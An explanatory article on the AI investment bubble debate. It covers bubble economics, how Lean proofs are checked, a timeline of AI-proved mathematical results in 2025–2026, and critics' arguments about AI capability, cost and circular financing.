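# The AI bubble debate and public judgement of what AI can do, including the reception of AI-written proofs

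## What a bubble is, how proofs are checked, and what AI has proved

The AI bubble debate is about whether investors and technology companies have put more money into artificial intelligence than it will ever earn back. It intensified through 2025 and 2026, as companies spent heavily on data centres and chips and the share prices of many AI firms climbed. In the same two years, AI systems went from solving competition problems for school students to proving some of the most famous open statements in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Some people dismiss the proofs because they believe the industry is a bubble, while others take the proofs as evidence that it is not.

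That argument mixes the question of what AI systems can do with the question of whether the money spent on them will earn a return. Researchers can test abilities today by setting a problem and checking the answer. Nobody can check the return for years, because it depends on profits that companies have not yet made and on what investors paid for a claim on them. A capability sceptic thinks that people overstate AI's abilities. An investment sceptic thinks that AI investment will not earn back its cost, whatever the technology can do. Someone can consistently think that the systems are brilliant but the shares are far too expensive, or that the systems are overrated but some of the shares are cheap.

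### What economists mean by a bubble

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and the most common definition of a bubble starts from there. Economists work out what those profits are worth today by discounting them: a dollar due in ten years counts for less than a dollar now, because its owner has to wait for it and may never see it. Let $D_t$ be the cash that a company will pay its owners in year $t$, and $r$ the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for bearing risk. The present value is

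$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[D_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $E$ stands for the expected amount, an average over possible futures weighted by how likely each one is. A bubble, on this definition, is a price well above $V$.

Small changes in the inputs can change $V$ a great deal. If the payments start at one dollar next year and grow at a steady rate $g$ forever, the sum simplifies to $1/(r-g)$. With $r$ at 8% and growth at 4%, the share is worth $25. With growth at 6%, it is worth $50. Two careful analysts who differ by two percentage points about long-run growth can therefore differ by a factor of two about the right price, and one may see a bubble where the other sees fair value.

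In the AI debate, a bubble is when asset prices or investment are well above what later profits will justify. The definition includes investment because a company can waste its own cash on a data centre without anyone trading its shares. Losses alone do not show that there was a bubble, because a good investment can still fail. For example, a stake with a one in ten chance of returning thirty times its price is worth buying, even though it loses everything nine times out of ten.

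In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger built on the work of the economist Hyman Minsky to describe a bubble as a sequence of events. An outside shock, often an invention, creates new chances for profit. Lenders supply credit to the people who pursue them, prices rise, and buyers start to buy because prices are rising. Then a few insiders sell or a large borrower fails, lenders pull back, and investors rush to sell. Minsky sorted borrowers by how they meet their debts. "Hedge" borrowers can pay both interest and principal out of income. "Speculative" borrowers can pay the interest but have to keep renewing the loan. "Ponzi" borrowers cannot cover even the interest, and depend on new loans or on selling assets at higher prices. A boom grows more fragile as borrowers move from hedge towards Ponzi finance, and an observer can track that shift in company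 accounts without having to forecast profits years ahead.

Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist best known for the theory of efficient markets, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. In his 2013 Nobel lecture, he defined a bubble as an irrational strong rise in price that implies a predictable strong decline, and argued that nobody had shown such declines to be predictable. Anyone who calls a price too high must assume what return investors require, so an apparent bubble may only mean that investors accept a lower return than the critic assumed. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, examined American industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years. It found support for Fama in that average returns after such a run-up were not unusually low, but the chance of a crash rose sharply, as his opponents would expect.

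Economists who use the word "bubble" may be looking for different evidence. One who compares prices with present value needs a forecast of AI profits. One who follows Kindleberger and Minsky looks at who has borrowed, from whom, and against what income. Fama would want a prediction of the fall in prices, made in advance and more accurate than chance.

### From capability to return

Between an AI system's best performance and an investor's gain lies a chain:

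capability → reliability → diffusion → revenue → profit → return to investors

Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task, and reliability is how often it does that task correctly in ordinary use. The two can differ greatly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics covering 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, so it produced a result on roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkable record in research mathematics, where failed attempts can be discarded with little harm, but the same success rate would be unacceptable in accounting or surgery.

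The gap widens on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and nobody catches them. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 95% of the time. A small gain per step can therefore determine whether a firm can hand over the whole job. Checking by people or software can have the same effect as a better model, though it adds expense.

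Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people. A reliable system may still go unused because a company has not reorganised its work around it, cannot give it access to confidential records, or does not know who is liable for its mistakes. There may also be few customers for what the system does well, as with proofs about the zeros of a function.

A technology can be widely used without bringing in much revenue. If several companies sell systems of nearly equal quality, they will undercut one another, and most of the benefit will go to users as lower prices. Some users pay nothing. The technology can therefore make a country richer even while its makers struggle to charge for it.

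Profit is what remains of revenue after costs, and the largest cost in AI is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A plausible change in the useful life of chips can raise the income a data centre must earn by half. For example, a data centre that costs $10 billion and lasts five years must bring in about $2.6 billion a year, after paying for electricity, staff and repairs, to give its investors a 10% annual return. If better chips make it obsolete after three years, it must bring in about $4 billion a year.

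The last link is the price the investor paid. Someone who pays $100 for a share worth $50 will probably do badly even if the company thrives as forecast. The profits may also go to a different company, such as a chip supplier or a customer that uses AI to cut costs.

A proof is evidence about what AI can do, which is the first item in the chain. It can raise a sensible estimate of what AI will earn, but only as far as the later links hold. A crash in share prices is equally indirect evidence about ability, because a failure at any link could have caused it, and several of those failures would be unrelated to what the systems can do.

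### How mathematicians accept a proof

A proof is a chain of logical steps that ends at the claim. For most of history, the only way to check one was for other experts to read it. An author circulates a manuscript, a journal sends it to referees, and specialists probe the parts that look weak. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Roytburg (2026) notes that a great proof can run to hundreds of pages and take months of explaining before experts trust it. The process is good but fallible. In *Accepted proofs* (2023), the number theorist Andrew Granville discusses how refereeing works in practice, famous recent mistakes, and how mathematicians responded to them.

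In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use for oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not fully certify it. Hales then set out to produce a formal proof, one written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the job took about 20 years of human labour and some 500,000 lines.

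Mathematicians most often write computer-checked proofs in Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean rests on type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which every object has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by mechanically confirming that the object has the claimed type.

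A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does this checking. A great deal of other software around it helps people and AI systems find proofs. That software doesn't need to be reliable, because the kernel still checks whatever it produces. So a proof's correctness doesn't depend on where it came from. A language model may have found it by luck, by brute force or by imitating an old paper, but the kernel rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't follow.

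Proofs in Lean rarely start from nothing. Mathlib, the shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code from over 700 contributors, by Hales's count. An author who needs a standard inequality cites it from Mathlib. At the bottom lie three standard axioms, which Lean takes without proof. Roughly, they are:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
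- When mathematicians group objects together as equivalent, they may treat the members of a group as the same object.
- From any collection that is not empty, one may choose a member.

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so an author cannot add a fourth to the standard three unnoticed. The list also shows any use of "sorry", the placeholder Lean users type for a missing proof.

Until recently, writing all this out by hand was too slow for most research, but AI systems now do it. Hales dates the change to 2026. His most striking example is Fermat's Last Theorem, for which a system from the AI company Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

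The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. Lean had accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the argument relied on an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

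Lean's developers have since made a repeat much harder. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four further kernels that can recheck any proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. That rules out programming errors in the kernel, but not in the compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program. A related kernel, con-ron, uses the same method but is written in Rust, so the two are very unlikely to share a compiler bug. A false theorem would now go undetected only if several independent programs wrongly accepted its proof in the same way.

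A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the famous problem as mathematicians understand it, so a person has to read it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He writes two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ makes the statement false. Lean still compiles the two lines because they only state the claim and don't try to prove it.

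That slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false version. The reverse mistake is more dangerous. If an author accidentally adds a condition that no number meets, the statement becomes true only because it applies to nothing, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof.

How much a person must read varies widely. For one October 2026 result about the Riemann zeta function, Leech and colleagues report a formal statement of nine lines that uses Mathlib's own definition. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also found that, of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not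 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Buzzard wants people to ask of any such claim. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the ordinary mathematical one? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves the one announced? Could the proof be exploiting an error in the kernel? Even compiling the code can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. To check what the code proves, people use a tool named comparator. A person writes the statement in a short file that depends only on trusted definitions. The tool then checks that the AI's code proves exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms, and that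 the kernel accepts the proof.

### What AI has proved

In a little over a year, AI systems moved from contest puzzles with known answers to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer.

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Several AI models solved five of the six problems. |
| February 2026 | First Proof | AI systems solved, at least in part, as many as eight of ten unpublished research problems. |
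| 20 May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. |
| 19 July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample to a 1939 conjecture about when a polynomial map is reversible. |
| 10 August 2026 | Zeros of the zeta function | Claude raised the share of zeros that provably satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. |
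| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes with an external force | An OpenAI model proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's mass release | OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. |
| 6 October 2026 | Quasi-Riemann result | A paper in that release proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. |
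| 26 October 2026 | Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI released a proof that a quantum theory of the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. |
| 20 November 2026 | Navier–Stokes without a force | Two mathematicians using AI proved that the equations can break down with no outside push. |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician working with Claude proved that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function lies on one line. |
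| 23 November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that one simple-looking quantity has no fast formula. |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for some of the world's best high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats the 2025 results as the tipping point. First Proof tested something closer to research. Its organisers took ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, from their own unreleased papers, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Entrants had a week. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. In the organisers' own trials, the best models then publicly available had proved two.

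Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and other arrangements give more. Erdős thought the maximum was about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$, which grows only slightly faster than $n$. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) explains that OpenAI's model found that the number can be higher, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious connection to plane geometry. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) dates the announcement of this result to 20 May.

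The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. At each point, the map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space nearby. If the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible close to that point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map must be reversible. Roytburg writes that in the counterexample the determinant is −2 at every point, but three different starting points land in the same place. The map cannot be reversed, because the destination alone does not show which of the three points it came from. Such a counterexample is much easier to check than most proofs, because one only has to compute a determinant and put three points into a formula.

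Three of the results concern the Riemann zeta function. For suitable numbers $s$ it is the endless sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function encodes the prime numbers, and each point where it equals zero adds finer detail to the picture of how the primes spread out. Apart from some "trivial" zeros that everyone understands, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they all sit on the strip's centre line, where the real part is exactly 1/2.

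One partial approach is to prove that at least a fixed share of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude raised that share to 67.2% by combining recent work of four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The staff member who prompted it, who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. The quasi-Riemann result of October shows that no zero lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, where earlier work had ruled out only a narrowing sliver, though it places no particular zero on the line. As Leech and colleagues explain, it follows that the number of primes below $x$ differs from its predicted value by roughly $x^{7/8}$ at most. The full hypothesis would lower this limit to about $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{24}$, the two limits are around $10^{21}$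 and $10^{12}$, which differ by a factor of a billion.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers checked it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also covers the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the primes that end in 7. Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for wider families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

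The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicans want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that within a finite time they give values no real fluid could have. The official prize problem allows an external force to act on the fluid, though most experts leave it out. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that the September proof uses such a force to produce blowup, following an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that a dispute over credit accompanied the proof. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove blowup without any force. Tao's (2026) *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* outlines their strategy, which is to use a computer to build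 an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then prove rigorously that an exact solution lies close by. A companion result, with Matei Coiculescu as a third author, does the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction.

Yang–Mills theory comes from particle physics. Physicists have calculated with it successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that the quantum version exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's proof established existence for the "pure" theory, which contains the carriers of the strong force but no matter. The prize problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", which means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. This was still unproved in late November, when Dan Kagan-Kans wrote *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling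 with the AI revolution* (2026).

OpenAI's October release covered a much wider range of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* places it between a set of ten results on 1 August and a set of three on 26 October. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 problems now have a full solution and another 27% have a solution in special cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson picked out several from his own field, among them Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Khot considered puzzles made of many small rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. He conjectured that telling puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can is NP-hard, and so almost certainly beyond any fast method. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, it would then also be NP-hard, for a whole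 range of optimisation problems, to find even a slightly better approximation than today's standard technique provides. Another paper proved that whatever a computer with very little memory can work out with random choices, it can also work out without them.

The last entry, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. It compares two numbers computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger grids, each product takes one entry from every row and column. The permanent is the sum of all such products, and the determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of them. A 20-by-20 grid has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products, but a shortcut familiar from solving simultaneous equations gives the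 determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs, which Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

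## The view that AI is a bubble resting on overstated abilities

The best-known critics of the AI boom agree that it is a bubble but disagree about how much the technology can do. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna doubt that its abilities are real. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, accepts the mathematical results but doubts that they carry over to much else. Ed Zitron, whose newsletter on the technology industry has nearly 115,000 subscribers, objects mainly to the cost, though he has also claimed several times that the models had stopped improving. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow considers AI an ordinary technology with an enormous stock swindle built around it.

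People who hold this view argue that investors have paid for systems that are supposed to replace or greatly speed up a large share of paid work. If the systems can't do that, they argue, the profits won't arrive, however remarkable the systems may be at something else.

### Unreliable even when mostly right

Zitron (2026), in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, starts with how miserable everyday software is to use. He argues that people want programs that work, but companies have spent years making them more convoluted. The same companies now sell a tool that can supposedly fix anything, yet nobody can trust it to do a job correctly every time, even one it mostly gets right. Newer versions can do more, but only with access to the user's files, which they may then delete.

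He had tried models on small tasks himself. One took half an hour to help him debug a Minecraft add-on for his son. In another session, a model installed a modification to the game, which he concedes was useful, but then broke several things when he asked for working controller menus. Models also explained a few crash logs to him. He grants that language models are "an interesting technology" and can speed up small units of work that a person can still follow, but he would never hand over a whole piece of work to one.

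A few evenings with Minecraft can't establish an error rate, but the complaint is consistent with how small failures at each step add up over a long task. The proofs don't refute it, because mathematicians can discard failed attempts. AI has since exceeded the limit Zitron put on the size of job it can do. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a large piece of work, though the system that wrote it had a program to check every line. His limit may still hold where a tired person is the only check.

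He has done much worse at judging how AI would progress. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed his forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which shows that Zitron claimed in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that the models were basically the same as a year before. Luu adds that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026. Yet in the August manifesto, twelve weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Zitron answered the question of what AI might do in another year with "the same thing, I guess?"

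More cautious sceptics also misjudged the pace. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier called the latest mathematical results stunning, but in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) he still placed AI models "nowhere near" experienced academic mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann results all followed within about three months. People can still argue about which parts of a mathematician's job the models do well, but the models are no longer "nowhere near" experienced mathematicians at proving theorems.

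Bender and Hanna make a deeper objection in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats "AI" as a marketing term for a loose collection of automation tools and calls language models machines for extruding synthetic text. Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. On this account, a model learns which words tend to go together but has no access to what they mean, so any truth in its output is a by-product of the text it learned from. Readers supply the meaning and then credit the machine with having thought it.

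The book came out in May 2025, two months before AI models did so well at the Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proof is an awkward case for its argument. Lean's kernel checks proofs about prime numbers without understanding what a prime number is, so a model could produce a correct proof even if Bender and Hanna are right that models lack meaning. Their practical warning against relying on text from such a machine loses its force wherever a program can check the text. Their account also doesn't explain how a model finds a proof. Almost every long string of plausible-looking Lean is wrong, so a system that reaches a correct proof of an open problem has some way of guiding its search.

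By November the phrase "stochastic parrots" had become a joke. Aaronson used it ironically in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which followed the Riemann announcement. So many readers took the title literally and complained that it demeaned the models that he added a note explaining the irony.

### Impressive but narrow

Marcus has praised the results each time and questioned what people conclude from them. On 21 May, the day after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, he called it "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. He added that outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had trained the model, what it cost to run, whether it still made things up, or how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve, so they couldn't work out its success rate.

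Much of that post is an email from Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, who attributed the success largely to patience. He wrote that most people who had worked on the problem believed Erdős and tried to prove him right, while the model kept pushing known techniques in search of a counterexample. He compared such systems to design software, which let architects draw more daring buildings but was not itself a better architect.

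OpenAI has since reported how many attempts it made, at least for its October release, where about one in eleven produced a result. Marcus's question about everyday accuracy remains open, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI is right in ordinary use.

On 22 November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) went further in his praise and called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argues that Claude could not have done it alone, because Alpöge, a mathematician of rare talent, guided the work over months. He adds that the work also relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no counterpart in medicine or business. In 2024 Marcus predicted that methods based on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and he thinks he has been proved right. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer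 that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and changed little outside chess. He concludes that current AI is still too untrustworthy for many uses and too unprofitable to justify the investment.

Marcus gets some of the details wrong. He says the proof is 250,000 pages long, a figure that came from Alpöge, who later admitted it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Marcus also says the news broke just after the stock market closed, and he cites the calm after-hours price of Anthropic's shares as a sign that investors agreed with him. But Aaronson had posted about the proof by 1:30 p.m. New York time.

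The point about human guidance is fair for the Riemann proof, although Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit than he gave himself (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*). But it describes the year's results as a whole poorly. The employee who prompted Anthropic's August result on the zeta function was not a mathematician. OpenAI's September run on Navier–Stokes took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

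Not all of the success depends on Lean. Newport thought the most important technical development in May was that a model had solved the problem by reasoning in words, without the elaborate supporting software that earlier systems needed. Marcus himself published Newport's observation, and it weakens his later argument that the methods can't be used outside mathematics because the tools can't be.

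The comparison with Deep Blue is partly right, because every attempt at chess or formal proof has an unambiguous result, which makes a machine much easier to improve. But IBM built Deep Blue to play one game, whereas Anthropic sells Claude as a general model for programming and office work. How well Claude does that other work is an open question that never arose for Deep Blue.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, draws the opposite lesson from the same feature. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which he expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore agree that testing is what matters, but they differ over how much valuable work can be tested.

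### The missing payoff

Zitron also calls the cost "inexcusable", an objection he has separated from the question of ability. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble*, an interviewer asked him whether people who believe in a bubble must also think the technology is bad. He replied that language models are "not a bad idea" and do somewhat interesting things, but cost five to ten times the revenue they bring in. A much cheaper model would remove a good part of his objection to the cost.

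In October, Zitron (2026) examined in *Exit Liquidity* whether AI's customers were benefiting financially, relying on the findings of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 index. He also found no sign of AI in national productivity growth. Meanwhile, the companies building the data centres were earning less on each dollar invested.

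These figures are good evidence that AI had not yet raised profits across the wider economy, but weaker evidence about what the systems can do. Firms take time to reorganise, and if every competitor in an industry adopts the same tool, most of the savings may go to customers, which leaves margins flat. Zitron responds to the argument that firms have yet to install AI properly by saying that AI's defenders keep changing how it should be judged. He has a point when they don't name a date by which the profits should appear.

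His claims about the AI companies themselves have held up less well. In July 2025, Zitron (2025) wrote in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* that everyone in the industry except Nvidia and the consultancies was losing money. By May 2026, Anthropic was projecting its first profitable quarter, with a profit of $559 million, though Marcus pointed out that a one-off discount on computing from SpaceX might have been worth more than that. Zitron had also called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. By Luu's figures, Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. But its operating profit rose by only 10% in that half-year, which fits Zitron's newer complaint about falling returns.

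Zitron's own estimates also warrant caution. Luu cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that a spreadsheet Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue skipped some days, counted others twice and treated two months as one. When Lee corrected these errors, the suspicious gap between the estimate and the company's numbers disappeared.

Zitron's figures from company filings are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public, lists over $430 billion of obligations that the company cannot cancel, even if its revenue falls short. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reports that some customers, shocked by their bills, have already set tighter spending limits or moved part of the work to cheaper Chinese models. This is bad for American AI companies' revenue, but customers who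 switch to cheaper models still want AI to do the work.

Doctorow has called AI a bubble since at least December 2023, when *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) distinguished bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that leave nothing. His best-known claim is that AI can't do your job, but an AI salesman can convince your boss to replace you with it anyway. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (Doctorow, 2025), he agreed with a questioner that a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies with no way to become profitable.

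In the July essay *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, Doctorow (2026) argues that bosses would buy AI that doesn't work because their companies are often monopolies or cartels, which can make their products worse without losing customers. They save on wages, and the public puts up with the result. If he is right, strong sales of AI are poor evidence that it does the job well. But sales figures couldn't count against his theory either, so testing it would require measuring the quality of the work before and after AI replaced the workers.

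Pellon (2026), in *The conflation problem*, accuses Doctorow of treating two questions as one, whether AI investment is a bubble and whether AI systems work, and cites studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 55% on particular tasks. The charge is a little unfair, because Doctorow gives a reason for linking them: the investment pays off only if AI replaces workers, and he thinks it can't. By September 2026 he was also drawing his own distinction, in a piece titled "LLMs are real, AI is fake". The weak point in his argument is the flat claim that AI can't do the jobs, which has to be settled occupation by occupation.

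In an earlier summary of the argument, Doctorow also predicted that companies would shut off their loss-making models when the bubble burst, leaving nobody to do the work. That now looks unlikely as a general outcome, because anyone can keep running a model whose weights are free to download. The proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, will also remain valid even if Anthropic goes bankrupt, so by Doctorow's own classification this bubble has left something behind.

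In the Jacobin interview *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he says that investors like AI because it lets them use money in place of expertise. They no longer have to persuade the only pharmacologist who understands some narrow subject to work for them. This explanation fits the mathematics surprisingly well. Running ten thousand agents for 88 hours on a famous equation is close to a literal case of it. The Riemann proof fits less well, because Anthropic also needed to hire a number theorist.

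### Circular financing

Zitron's third argument is that AI companies pay for one another's growth. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker then reports $8 billion in sales that it funded itself. If the start-up later finds enough customers to pay for its next order, the investment was ordinary start-up funding. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses both the value of its stake and a large buyer.

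The largest announced deal of this kind came in September 2025, when Nvidia said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI to help build data centres. Fortune (2025) described it as one of a series of deals in which Nvidia invested in or lent to its customers, and noted that suppliers in many industries do some of this. In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)*, Zitron makes the stronger claim that Nvidia's biggest customers are mostly funded by Nvidia.

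His own numbers don't support that. He attributes 50% to 60% of Nvidia's AI chip sales to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta. By Luu's figures, Google's parent company, Microsoft and Meta together made about $200 billion of operating profit in the first half of 2026, mostly from older businesses such as advertising and software, so they don't need Nvidia's money. The charge is more plausible for Nvidia's other customers, which include "neoclouds", companies that borrow to buy Nvidia's chips and then rent them out. Even there, Zitron concedes in *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)* that Nvidia is not, to his knowledge, doing anything outright fraudulent.

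CleanTechnica's *"Circular" Financing in AI & Big Tech* (2026) objects to the word "circular" because money keeps pouring in from outside. Analysts at Morningstar doubt that Nvidia is pushing chips onto the customers it funds, since doing so tends to end badly for chip makers. Nvidia has also promised to pay for any capacity that goes unused at the neocloud CoreWeave, so overselling there would cost it money.

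Outside money makes the arrangement less circular but potentially more dangerous. In August 2026 executives from large Wall Street lenders appeared on television with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to promote a plan to finance more AI infrastructure. ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) warns that a shortfall in AI revenue could now spread to chip suppliers, cloud companies and private lenders at once. It also warns that such deals make it harder to tell real demand from purchases funded by investors. Marcus raised a similar worry about a new Nvidia deal that month in *Circular financing reaches new heights*.

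So the financing is a good reason to distrust reported sales as a measure of demand. It has no bearing on whether a model can prove a theorem, because the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs, rejects a false proof however the model's developer is financed.

### Mathematics as an advertisement

AI-written proofs challenge the view that the industry oversells its systems, and people who hold that view often reply that the proofs are themselves marketing. A commenter on Marcus's May post, who identified himself as a mathematician, argued that pure mathematics is a perfect subject for advertising because everyone thinks it takes enormous intelligence, parts of it are easy to verify, and there is no demand for it outside the profession.

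Others have said much the same about the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity" for the superintelligence they want to build. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) parodies the opening of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, with a narrator who can't remember whether mathematics died last week or the week before, and adds that it "could have been pre-IPO". Some people went further and shared a false refutation of the proof.

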